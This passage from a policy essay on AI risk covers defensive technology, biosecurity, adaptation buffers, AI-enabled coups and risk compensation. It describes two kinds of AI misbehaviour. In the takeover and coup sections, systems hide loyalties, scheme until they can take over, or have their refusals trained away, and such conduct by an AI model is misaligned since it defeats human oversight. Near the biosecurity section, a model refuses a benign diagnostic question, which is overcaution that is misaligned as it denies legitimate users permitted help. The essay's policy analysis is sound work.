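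If liability isn't enough, Buterin's second fallback would be to give the world the ability to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical time. He isn't calling for such a cut now. One way to do it would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies each approve them every week. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so a government couldn't exempt its army.

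Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. On this view, a pause is meant to give people time to finish the defences.

### Differential development and societal adaptation

Buterin's plan is a version of differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Bostrom's principle doesn't require power to be spread widely, so a secret government laboratory that developed a universal vaccine would fit it well but would fit d/acc only in part.

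*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines societal adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. This includes laws, emergency drills and compensation schemes as well as technology.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" argues that adaptation will matter more over time because controlling AI itself will get harder. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. A government that wanted to control every system above a fixed level of ability would have to watch more and more people, eventually including private citizens.

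Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three stages and illustrate them with a criminal who tries to steal a weapons company's designs by sending its staff convincing AI-written emails. Avoidance makes the attempt less likely. For instance, the company can keep its employees' contact details private. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, perhaps by limiting how many employees can open sensitive files. Remedy reduces the damage after a break-in. For example, the company can plant false documents among the real ones so that the thief can't tell which designs work.

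The stages work as layers, so a failure at one doesn't have to lead to disaster. A purely technical plan could miss some of them. For example, a country might have excellent software for detecting intruders but no plan for restarting its power grid.

### Five defences against a pandemic

Biology is a harder test for defensive technology than computer security because most of the defences are physical goods. But the benefits are broader, since most of these defences work against natural diseases and accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

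| Defence | Readiness and use in 2025–26 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | The methods exist and many suppliers use them voluntarily | Staff to investigate suspicious orders |
| Early detection | Wastewater tests for known diseases are in use, but searching for unknown ones is less developed | Sampling and analysis every week, even without an outbreak |
| Protective equipment | Good respirators are on sale | Buying, storing and replacing them |
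| Cleaner indoor air | Filters and ventilation are mature, but most buildings have no infection-control target | Equipment, maintenance and electricity |
| Fast vaccines | The first Covid vaccines took about 11 months | Research, trials and spare factory capacity |

Screening DNA orders is an avoidance measure. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. US rules on screening grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In May, Trump told officials to revise or replace the rules. Partial coverage protects less than one might expect, because even if suppliers with 90% of the market screen their orders, an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

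The earlier an outbreak is detected, the smaller it is when people start responding. If each case infects three others, noticing the disease three rounds of infection sooner means the latest round is 27 times smaller (3 × 3 × 3). But most routine tests look for known diseases, and an engineered one might be new.

Respirators need little further research, but hospitals ran short of protective equipment in early 2020 because too little of it was where it was needed. At an assumed $30 each, reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, plus storage and replacement parts.

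Cleaner air works before anyone has noticed an outbreak, and it requires nothing of the people in the room. In 2023 the American engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings, but owners have to follow it only where an authority adopts it. Fitting ten million rooms with air cleaners at an assumed $300 each would cost $3 billion before electricity and new filters. That is a large public programme but a small sum next to the trillions of dollars that Covid cost.

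Vaccines are usually the last defence to arrive in an outbreak. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and that December Britain authorised the first vaccine backed by results from a large trial. Governments and researchers have since set a target of 100 days. But in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines were the quickest type to develop in 2020.

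AI may speed up vaccine design without making vaccines available much sooner, because trials and manufacturing take most of the time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar point about medicines in general. They want researchers to ask how trials could become faster, instead of treating slow trials as proof that AI can't help.

### How the measures combine

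Several measures can together stop an outbreak that none of them would stop alone. Suppose each case infects three others, and cleaner air, respirators and prompt testing each cut transmission by 30%. Each case then infects 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 1.03 others, so the outbreak still grows slightly. A fourth measure of the same strength, such as asking contacts of infected people to stay at home, lowers the number to 0.72, and the outbreak shrinks.

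Starting from 1,000 cases, an outbreak with a reproduction number of 1.03 would have about 1,330 cases in the tenth round of infection, and one with a reproduction number of 0.72 would have about 38. With no measures, the same calculation gives 59 million.

Multiplying the effects assumes that the measures are independent, so that each removes 30% of the transmission the others leave. But they might not be independent. Suppose each measure works because half the population adopts it and those people spread the disease 60% less. If the same half adopts all four, the other half spreads the disease as before. Each case then infects 1.54 others on average, and adding more measures that only the careful half adopts could not bring this below 1.5. This is a shared failure, because the same group's refusal weakens every measure. Cleaner air in schools, shops and offices is valuable partly because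 it also protects people who refuse everything else.

Buterin imagines a combination like this in a story set in 2042. Most people rely on filtered air. When a new virus appears, 60% of them also put on a mask if a pocket air tester detects it and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out. The filters are essential to this result. Even if these precautions stopped all transmission from those 60%, a disease that would otherwise spread from each case to three people would still spread to 1.2 on average. If filters had already lowered that number from three to two, the precautions would reduce it to 0.8.

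These measures can also partly make up for slow vaccines. If a round of infection takes five days, a vaccine that needs 100 days arrives after 20 rounds. An outbreak that started with 1,000 cases per round would have grown to about 1,800 per round at 1.03, but to about 5.5 million at 1.54. At 1.03, even an 11-month wait would bring it only to about 6,800. (These figures ignore immunity and any change in people's behaviour.)

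Containing a more infectious disease takes more measures. If each case infected eight others, four independent measures that each cut transmission by 30% would lower that number to 1.9, and it would take six to bring it below one. The country in this example could handle many diseases, but an attacker who could choose the disease might look for one that the country couldn't contain.

### The adaptation buffer

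In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when the leading developers first reach a capability and when almost anyone can get it. People can use this delay to prepare defences, because they know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner wrote the essay in 2025 partly in reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner thinks each of these could be useful for a while but doubts that they can work indefinitely. The first model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus may be extremely expensive to train, but training one to match it gets cheaper every year. This is why the comparison with nuclear weapons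 fails. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was possible only because the weapons need enriched uranium. Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large enough plot of land.

The buffer is useful only if people build defences during it. Suppose a defence takes 18 months to build and install. The table shows how many months almost anyone would have the dangerous capability before the defence is ready.

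| When work on the defence starts | With a 6-month buffer | With a 12-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| A year before the capability appears | 0 | 0 |
| When the capability first appears | 12 | 6 |
| When almost anyone can use it | 18 | 18 |

Doubling the buffer halves the dangerous period if work starts when the capability appears, but doesn't shorten it if everyone waits until the capability has spread. A good forecast helps more than a longer buffer because it lets people start sooner. Toner therefore recommends short delays before developers release powerful models openly, and better forecasts of what the next models will be able to do.

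Toner lists measures against biological threats, including DNA screening, stockpiles and broad-spectrum antivirals, but she describes her list as a non-expert's sketch. She also doubts that the strategy would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

### The trial of 153 novices

In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to do this. The largest public experiment on the question took place that summer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the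 internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they didn't finish.

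Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people do worse, to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there probably wasn't a large effect but there were signs of a modest one.

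The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on the complete sequence of tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, so the results provide little evidence about whether a novice could carry out a whole project.

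*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used AI conversations and laboratory notebooks to show that the models had often given participants wrong advice. The low success rates had at first seemed to be due to a lack of practical skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone. In one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people with AI had chosen the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had ended up with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

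According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial could find a larger effect. Although the 2025 result is good evidence about the models of that summer, it is weak evidence about current ones.

Results from computer-based tests are more worrying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of eight sets of biology tasks, and better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. So a person with AI may be able to plan work that they can't yet carry out.

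AI still has weaknesses in planning too. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on the laboratory's own decisions. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. This limits how much AI can help an attacker and, equally, how much it can speed up work on a vaccine.

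### Months for attackers, years for defenders

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, but the gap in biology may be different. One informal comparison suggests it may be small, at least for ordinary questions. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), an expert graded reports that several models wrote on a method for finding pathogens in patient samples. Two open-weight models scored 85% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. The comparison used only one question and one grader, so it can't measure the lag, and it didn't test anything dangerous.

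The same comparison shows that people can use these models without owning the hardware. The tester rented access online, and the whole comparison cost $4.59. Buterin expects five years to pass between a model running on a supercomputer and running on a laptop, and Toner often expects only a couple of years. For many purposes, though, that buffer ends when a developer releases the model's weights, long before it can run on a laptop.

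Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question on biosecurity grounds, although the method helps doctors identify infections. Hugging Face's responders had the same problem when safeguards blocked their analysis of an attack. Developers need a way to give trusted biologists fuller access during the buffer if they want to use it for defence.

Few biological defences can be deployed in four to seven months. Respirators might be, if manufacturers already have the capacity. Even the record-breaking Covid vaccines took 11 months, and renovating a country's buildings would take years. Governments therefore have to start well before a dangerous model exists, but the evidence they need takes a long time to gather. METR (2026) reports that the novice trial cost $1.9 million and that a trial on this scale took four people more than a year. At the present lag, open-weight models could surpass the models being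 tested before such a trial ended.

METR thinks future trials could be faster, now that researchers know how to run them. Their cost is small for an AI company or a government. But waiting for conclusive results would use up the whole buffer, so it makes sense to start with defences that are worth having anyway. Cleaner air, for example, would reduce flu and other airborne infections even if no one used AI to make a virus.

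### Attackers who can choose where to attack

Calling a technology "defensive" assumes it helps defenders more than attackers, which depends on how people use it. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that AI's capabilities can serve both sides, as they do in computer security. In biology, the virology knowledge that lets a model design vaccines may also let it help an attacker. Bernardi and colleagues warn that restricting that knowledge could hinder students and scientists who work on disease.

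AI has no single offence-defence balance. The balance differs between software and biology, and it can change within one field, for instance if a new type of vaccine cuts development from a year to a few weeks. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a particular tool favours defence than whether AI in general does. Filters, respirators and backup power help attackers very little, so speeding up their development is safer than speeding up general research on viruses.

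A more difficult objection is that defences in one field help less against an adversary that can switch to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophic attack has a 30% chance of success through biology, 20% through computer networks and 15% through mass persuasion, and that new biological defences cut the 30% to 5%. Against terrorists who know only biology, the defences remove 25 percentage points of risk. A superhuman AI system equally capable in all three fields would switch to computer networks, so its chance of success would fall by only 10 points, to 20%. To get the risk below 15%, defenders would have to strengthen defences in the other two fields as well.

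Buterin applies d/acc to an AI takeover. A hostile system might hack computers, release a plague or persuade people to trust it, and each method has its own kind of defence. A filter or a stockpile still works if alignment fails, unlike a defence that relies on aligned AI. But a system much more capable than people could find a method that nobody has thought of, which defenders can't stockpile against.

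Critics also object to the historical argument for optimism. Societies have repeatedly solved problems that technology created, such as smog and acid rain, but those problems lasted for years before anyone fixed them. If the first serious failure is an AI takeover, people may not get a chance to fix it. Toner limits the adaptation strategy to misuse for a similar reason, since people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

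Defences may still help against a misaligned system that isn't superhuman. Such a system might be good at only one kind of attack, and making that attack harder would force it to wait or risk exposure. It is unknown how far defences can raise the capability needed for a takeover.

Filters and patches do almost nothing about structural failure. Bernardi and colleagues suggest other adaptations for a society that gradually hands its decisions to AI. Governments could restrict automation in high-stakes roles, require people to approve certain decisions and remove harmful AI decision-makers from important positions. But these measures rely on the same institutions that structural failure would weaken. For example, an agency that already depends on AI may be unable to remove it.

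### Why resilience gets less attention

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt by identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested.

Kapoor and colleagues go further and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They state this as a founding principle of their new research organisation, and don't support it there with figures on spending. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, with alignment as only one part. Even if resilience is the most neglected defence, that alone doesn't show that another dollar would do more good on resilience than on alignment, because its benefit also depends on how much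 risk it would remove.

However, there is good reason to expect that defensive technology will be neglected. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the benefits of resilience are spread widely while the costs fall on a few. Suppose cleaner air in an office building costs the owner $10,000, saves the owner $4,000 in sick leave and saves everyone else $20,000. The investment is worthwhile for society, but the owner would lose $6,000 by making it.

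A subsidy of more than $6,000 would change the owner's decision, and so could a building code. Buterin, who distrusts central planning, prefers to improve the way people fund public goods. In one of his proposals, jurors compare two projects at a time and say which contributed more to a particular result. AI models then extend these judgements to thousands of other projects, and the jurors' answers determine which models to trust. This could direct money to obscure but important work, such as maintaining a small program that many other programs depend on. It would be less useful for a vaccine factory, which needs large, reliable funding for years.

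Resilience may receive new funding, as Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* presents it as the theme of the OpenAI Foundation's next major programme. For comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that adaptation receives 27% of spending on climate change. People in that field have argued for decades about how large that share should be.

Money for equipment won't help much if nobody knows who should act. Mengesha finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm but neglect how organisations would coordinate their response if prevention failed. Nuclear safety and pandemic planning suggest some remedies, including commitments made in advance, shared procedures and permanent forums where the relevant organisations meet. Governments could test these measures cheaply with drills. In one drill, officials might be told that a new virus is spreading in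 three cities, and then have to find out how many respirators they have, who can release them and how long delivery takes.

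## When does strength on one route make another more dangerous?

An offset can be negative, meaning that reducing one risk increases another. In the invented example, the risk of catastrophe was 20% from misalignment, 10% from misuse and 15% from structural failure, or about 39% in total. Suppose better alignment cuts the misalignment risk to 10% but also gives would-be dictators AI systems they can rely on, so the misuse risk rises to 14%. The total falls to about 34%, compared with 31% if the misuse risk had stayed at 10%. If the misuse risk had doubled to 20%, the total would not have fallen.

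### Aligned with whom?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this danger as a dilemma about AGI that is better than people at practically all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI may try to take power from humanity, because power helps with almost any goal, but the people who direct an aligned one could use it to do the same. Taking over a country requires a long plan, and nobody can carry one out with a system that keeps pursuing its own goals. Misalignment therefore gives some accidental protection against misuse, which alignment removes.

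Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the conflict is avoidable in principle. The danger is to people outside the group a system is aligned with, and if that group included everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody would be outside it. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to carry out a dictator's plan. They suggest looking for such systems among designs that have limited goals, such as finishing one task tonight, or that rely on learned habits instead of planning far ahead. A system whose goals stayed fixed when its owner's goals changed would also be harder to misuse, but it would become misaligned if the owner had a good reason for the change.

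All these designs make AI less useful, which gives competing developers a reason to avoid them. A partially aligned system could also combine both dangers if it were obedient enough to carry out one terrible attack but not reliable enough to leave people in control.

In practice, the effect on misuse depends on the technique.

| Approach | How it helps with alignment | How it could affect misuse |
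|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings from people or from another AI system | Makes a model helpful, honest and harmless | A helpful model also helps attackers, and a little further training can remove its refusals |
| Representation engineering | Strengthens traits such as honesty inside the model | Anyone with access to the model's internals can weaken the same traits |
| Corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) | Lets developers fix bad goals | Whoever controls the system can give it new goals |
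| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | Makes jailbreaks harder, with no direct way of adding to misuse |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter speculative and examine only a few techniques. The most straightforward danger comes from people who can retrain the model, because refusals don't protect against them.

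The argument is weaker as a reason to do less alignment research. Customers pay for systems that follow instructions, so companies would make AI obedient even if nobody worried about a takeover. Research that only makes a model more obedient may add little misuse risk or safety beyond what would have come anyway. Work on robustness, or on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, looks better for both safety and misuse risk.

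*Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* suggests that if democracies allow AGI at all, they might develop AGI that isn't aligned with anyone, to prevent a dangerous concentration of power. The essay compares such a system to institutions like universities and constitutional courts. A court can protect people from a president partly because it doesn't take the president's orders. But while citizens can replace judges or amend a constitution, they might be unable to correct a far more capable system that took orders from nobody. The proposal therefore reduces the risk of misuse but accepts more of the risk that alignment was meant to remove.

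### Coups without soldiers

Most safeguards against misuse are designed to stop outsiders, such as a terrorist who asks a chatbot about viruses. They do much less to stop a head of government or a company's chief executive, who may have the authority to switch them off. Better computer security doesn't stop these people either, because they don't need to steal the model.

Leaders who try to seize power currently need other people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but elite units didn't carry out the planned assault on the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 analysis by Tom Davidson and colleagues, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers who might otherwise refuse.

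Suppose a seizure of power needs ten commanders to obey, and each independently has a 70% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 3%. If loyal AI systems replace eight of them, the chance rises to 49%. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, but each replacement still makes the seizure easier.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup possible. A leader could openly deploy AI systems loyal to the leader and not to the law. Someone inside a company could give its models a secret loyalty, which might survive when those models helped build their successors or when an army bought them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design, while everyone who might resist had much weaker AI.

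The analysis recommends several safeguards:

- Developers should write rules that forbid their models to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and outside groups should test whether the models follow them.
- Auditors should look for secret loyalties, and tight security should stop staff from adding them or from using versions without safeguards.
- Several independent groups should have access to the most capable systems and know what they can do.
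- Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

An AI system can follow a rule against helping with coups and still be corrigible, because it can refuse to take part in something without resisting when people switch it off or retrain it. But plotters can then retrain it to help them. So the rule protects people only if retraining a model requires the consent of several people who are unlikely to join the same plot. The plotters would then at least have to reveal themselves to somebody when they asked for a version without refusals.

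Some of these safeguards also protect against misalignment. An audit that can find a hidden loyalty to a chief executive might also find a hidden goal that nobody intended. The two dangers can make each other worse. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems with power and couldn't easily use people to control them. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

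### One AI project or several?

Governments could make AI safer by centralizing its development. With one project instead of five, nobody has to cut safety work to stay ahead of a domestic rival, guards have fewer buildings to protect, and terrorists have fewer developers to steal from. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

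But whoever controls the only project has exclusive access to its AI, which makes a coup easier. Other companies can no longer warn the public that the project's AI has become dangerously capable, or supply a parliament with systems that could help it resist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five competing projects create a 20% risk of an AI takeover and a 3% risk that someone uses AI to seize power. If merging them cuts the takeover risk to 12% and raises the seizure risk to 8%, the merger lowers the total. If the seizure risk rises to 12% instead, the total is about the same as before.

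Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI unless necessary to reduce other risks, and want any central project to have protections against a coup from the start. The least dangerous form of central control may be a regulator that can stop several companies from training a model but has no powerful AI of its own. It could still abuse its power, for example by shutting down a company the president disliked, but it couldn't easily use AI to replace an army.

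A government that needs a central project can divide authority over it. Suppose five officials oversee the project, and each has an independent 10% chance of supporting an illegal seizure of power. Each also has a 20% chance of being unreachable or refusing when the project urgently needs to shut down a dangerous system.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough officials support a seizure | Chance that an urgent shutdown fails |
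|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring more approvals protects against a coup but makes emergencies more dangerous. The government can avoid most of this conflict by using different rules for different decisions. Any one of five officials could shut a system down, while at least three would have to agree to deploy it or change its goals. But one nervous or hostile official could then keep halting useful work. Requiring more approvals also protects less if the officials don't act independently. If the same president appointed all five, they might all support the same coup, and requiring five signatures would protect little better than requiring one.

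### Sharing access and information

Shared access spreads power, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse or leak a model. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, publishing the weights, the most extreme form of sharing, makes both misalignment and misuse harder to prevent, but it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from collecting in a few hands. Giving access only to a few bodies that don't answer to the project's leader, such as a court, a legislature and outside auditors, provides much of the protection against a coup with less risk of misuse or leaks. This won't satisfy people who think one person or group could take control of all these bodies.

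Rivals can share knowledge too. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries with a country that is behind, which gives up one dangerous kind of technology in exchange. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't making weapons. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because both sides do better by keeping it. But the leader loses part of its advantage, and its discoveries might help the other country in ways the leader didn't expect.

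Transparency about capabilities makes it harder to prepare in secret for a coup or for breaking an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each see only what the other has deployed. A company that can hide a new model for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to stop pacing its development.

But faster information doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies would both like to stop, but neither is sure that the other is rational enough to stop too. With moderate trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each company can wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first, and development continues while both wait. Once detection is fast enough, a company loses little by stopping first, and the problem goes away.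 Publishing details of how a model works may also help a competitor copy it.

### More steps when each one is safer

People may respond to a protection by taking more risk. Suppose a developer takes ten steps towards more capable AI, each with an independent 2% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 18.3% (1 − 0.98^10). Safety researchers then halve the risk of each step, which cuts the total to 9.6%. If the developer feels safer and takes fifteen steps instead, the total is 14.0%, and taking about twenty steps would cancel the reduction entirely.

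This is risk compensation, and competition can make it stronger. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying AI competition, explains one version in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model, developed by Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three colleagues, companies can make their AI more capable by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes AI of any given capability safer. Each company can then keep its AI at the same capability and be safer, or give up some of the added safety to build more powerful AI and beat its rivals.

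*Racing to Ruin* has a similar mechanism, and one of its examples shows how the total risk can rise. As two companies advance, the disaster rate starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The extra profit from going further justifies the risk only until the disaster rate reaches 0.8, so the companies stop by then at the latest. If a discovery halves the danger at every level of technology, the disaster rate starts at 0.1, and the latest stopping point moves from 3.5 to 5.2 units of time.

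If both companies go all the way to this limit, the chance of a disaster on the way is 1 − e^(−(0.8 − s)/0.4), where s is the starting rate. The discovery lowers s from 0.2 to 0.1, which raises the chance from 78% to 83%, because the companies now pass through the levels of danger from 0.1 to 0.2 as well as every level from 0.2 to 0.8.

If a technical barrier or a law capping capabilities stops the companies at the old limit of 3.5, the same discovery instead cuts the chance of disaster from 78% to 53%. The safety research is worth much more with the cap than without it, so institutions and alignment are complements here.

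### When does safer technology raise the total risk?

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) examines this question for two states racing to deploy a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race, by an amount that depends on their enmity, meaning how bad each thinks the other's victory would be.

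In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states hold back and use only the weaker version, even if the second catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version while it is ahead, but both states deploy the most powerful one if they become tied. Below 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

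| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Total risk that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|
| 21% | 4% |
| 18% | 9% |
| 16% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 5% |

Given the example's other numbers, cutting the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% would quadruple the total risk shown in the table. Researchers would have to cut the risk of each deployment to about 5% to undo most of that increase. So making a technology safer raises the total risk when people have been avoiding it because of the danger, and the improvement is big enough to persuade them to use it but too small to make it safe.

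This problem mostly disappears when rivals are already reckless. States with high enmity deploy dangerous technology even when the risk is large, so safety research has less effect on how cautious they are. Modeling Cooperation reaches a similar conclusion about companies that already operate close to the highest performance they can afford. These companies can't take much more risk in response to safety improvements, so the improvements reduce total risk.

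The models differ on how likely total risk is to rise. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise highly unlikely in practice, because in its model this happens only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and the winner of the race depends on performance in a particular way. It expects companies to use up some or all of the extra safety, but rarely more. The models may differ partly because the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* choose between a few versions of a technology, so a small change in safety can push them to a much more dangerous one. Companies that can adjust their risk smoothly would respond to a small change in safety with a small change in risk.

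The kind of safety work also matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies risk disaster only when their AI gets ahead of safety research. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as AI could at full speed, and the disaster rate for being ahead is constant. With the profit figures from one of the paper's examples, companies can sustain a safe pace only if that rate is at least 0.5. A fix that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 would make racing more attractive than pacing, so companies that had faced no risk would now face a rate of 0.4. But if safety research advances 90% as fast as AI could, a rate of 0.1 is enough to sustain pacing, because a company gains much less by running ahead. In this model, faster safety research therefore encourages restraint, while a measure that only lowers the disaster rate for being ahead can discourage it.

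### Evidence from roads, medicine and a laboratory race

Seat belts are the classic example of risk compensation, because a driver who feels safer may drive faster. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as seat belt laws came into force. They found that wearing belts reduced traffic deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

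Behaviour did change somewhat in PROUD, a British trial of a drug that prevents HIV. The 544 gay and bisexual men and other participants, all at high risk of HIV, received the drug either immediately or a year later. Three people in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the delayed group, an 86% reduction after adjusting for time spent in the trial. A larger share of the immediate group reported sex without a condom with ten or more partners (21% compared with 12%), but rates of other sexually transmitted infections were similar. Any extra risk-taking was far too small to cancel the drug's benefit.

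These results suggest that people usually keep most of the benefit of a protection, but AI developers may keep less. A careless driver can die in a crash and gains little by arriving first, whereas an AI company could gain an enormous market by moving first and would mostly endanger outsiders. Modeling Cooperation lists competition, harm to others and a lack of regulation among the conditions that make risk compensation worse, and AI development has all three to some degree.

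*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a closer comparison. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. Their choices depended partly on what the opponent had done before, and they chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. This fits the prediction in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a capable state losing to a bitter rival will cut corners. The experiment doesn't measure how people respond when the technology becomes safer, so the size of risk compensation in AI remains unknown.

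Slowing a rival can therefore backfire. Export controls that keep a hostile country slightly behind might make it more reckless than if it were level with the leader. But Stafford and colleagues find that if the country is so far behind that it can't win even by cutting corners, or if it doesn't much mind losing, the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up.

### Safety effort as a thermostat

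A government can also relax because a protection has worked. One argument from 2026 is that safety effort works like a thermostat. When AI systems cause visible trouble, companies and governments worry and spend more on safety. The trouble then becomes rarer, people worry less, and the effort falls. A charity that pays to prevent small incidents may therefore only replace work that those incidents would have prompted companies to do.

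Society adjusts its precautions to the danger people can see, but a scheming AI system that behaves well until it can take over gives no warning. Preventing minor incidents could therefore do harm overall, because a frightening but contained accident might have led to a treaty before such a system existed. Cappelen and colleagues' story of a safety technology that works in 2030 and fails in 2040 follows the same logic. People who accept the argument prefer to fund work that doesn't hide warnings, such as political advocacy, methods for verifying treaties, and alignment research aimed at much more capable systems. Some would also hold back tools for controlling AI until the systems are capable enough to take over if the tools aren't used.

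Recent events give the argument some support. OpenAI paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, and leading companies signed the White House accord within three months. The attack probably made the danger easier to believe in, though AI's growing capabilities were also a reason for these steps.

But people often ignore warnings or respond weakly. No treaty followed the early chatbot's threats to a user, and the accord that followed the Hugging Face attack is only voluntary. A warning can also prompt the wrong response, such as a rush to build a national AI project before a rival does.

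Suppose a small incident has a 20% chance of leading to a law that would cut the risk of a later catastrophe from 10% to 7%. Preventing the incident removes that chance, which adds 0.6 percentage points to the later risk (20% of three points). If the method used to prevent the incident also works on more dangerous systems and cuts the later risk by one point, using it still lowers that risk overall. If the method only hides a symptom, the thermostat argument applies.

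Incidents also hurt people, and nobody can choose their size in advance. A company that leaves a fault in place hoping for a useful scare might get an attack that shuts down a hospital. It would also be risking the safety of people who never agreed to it.

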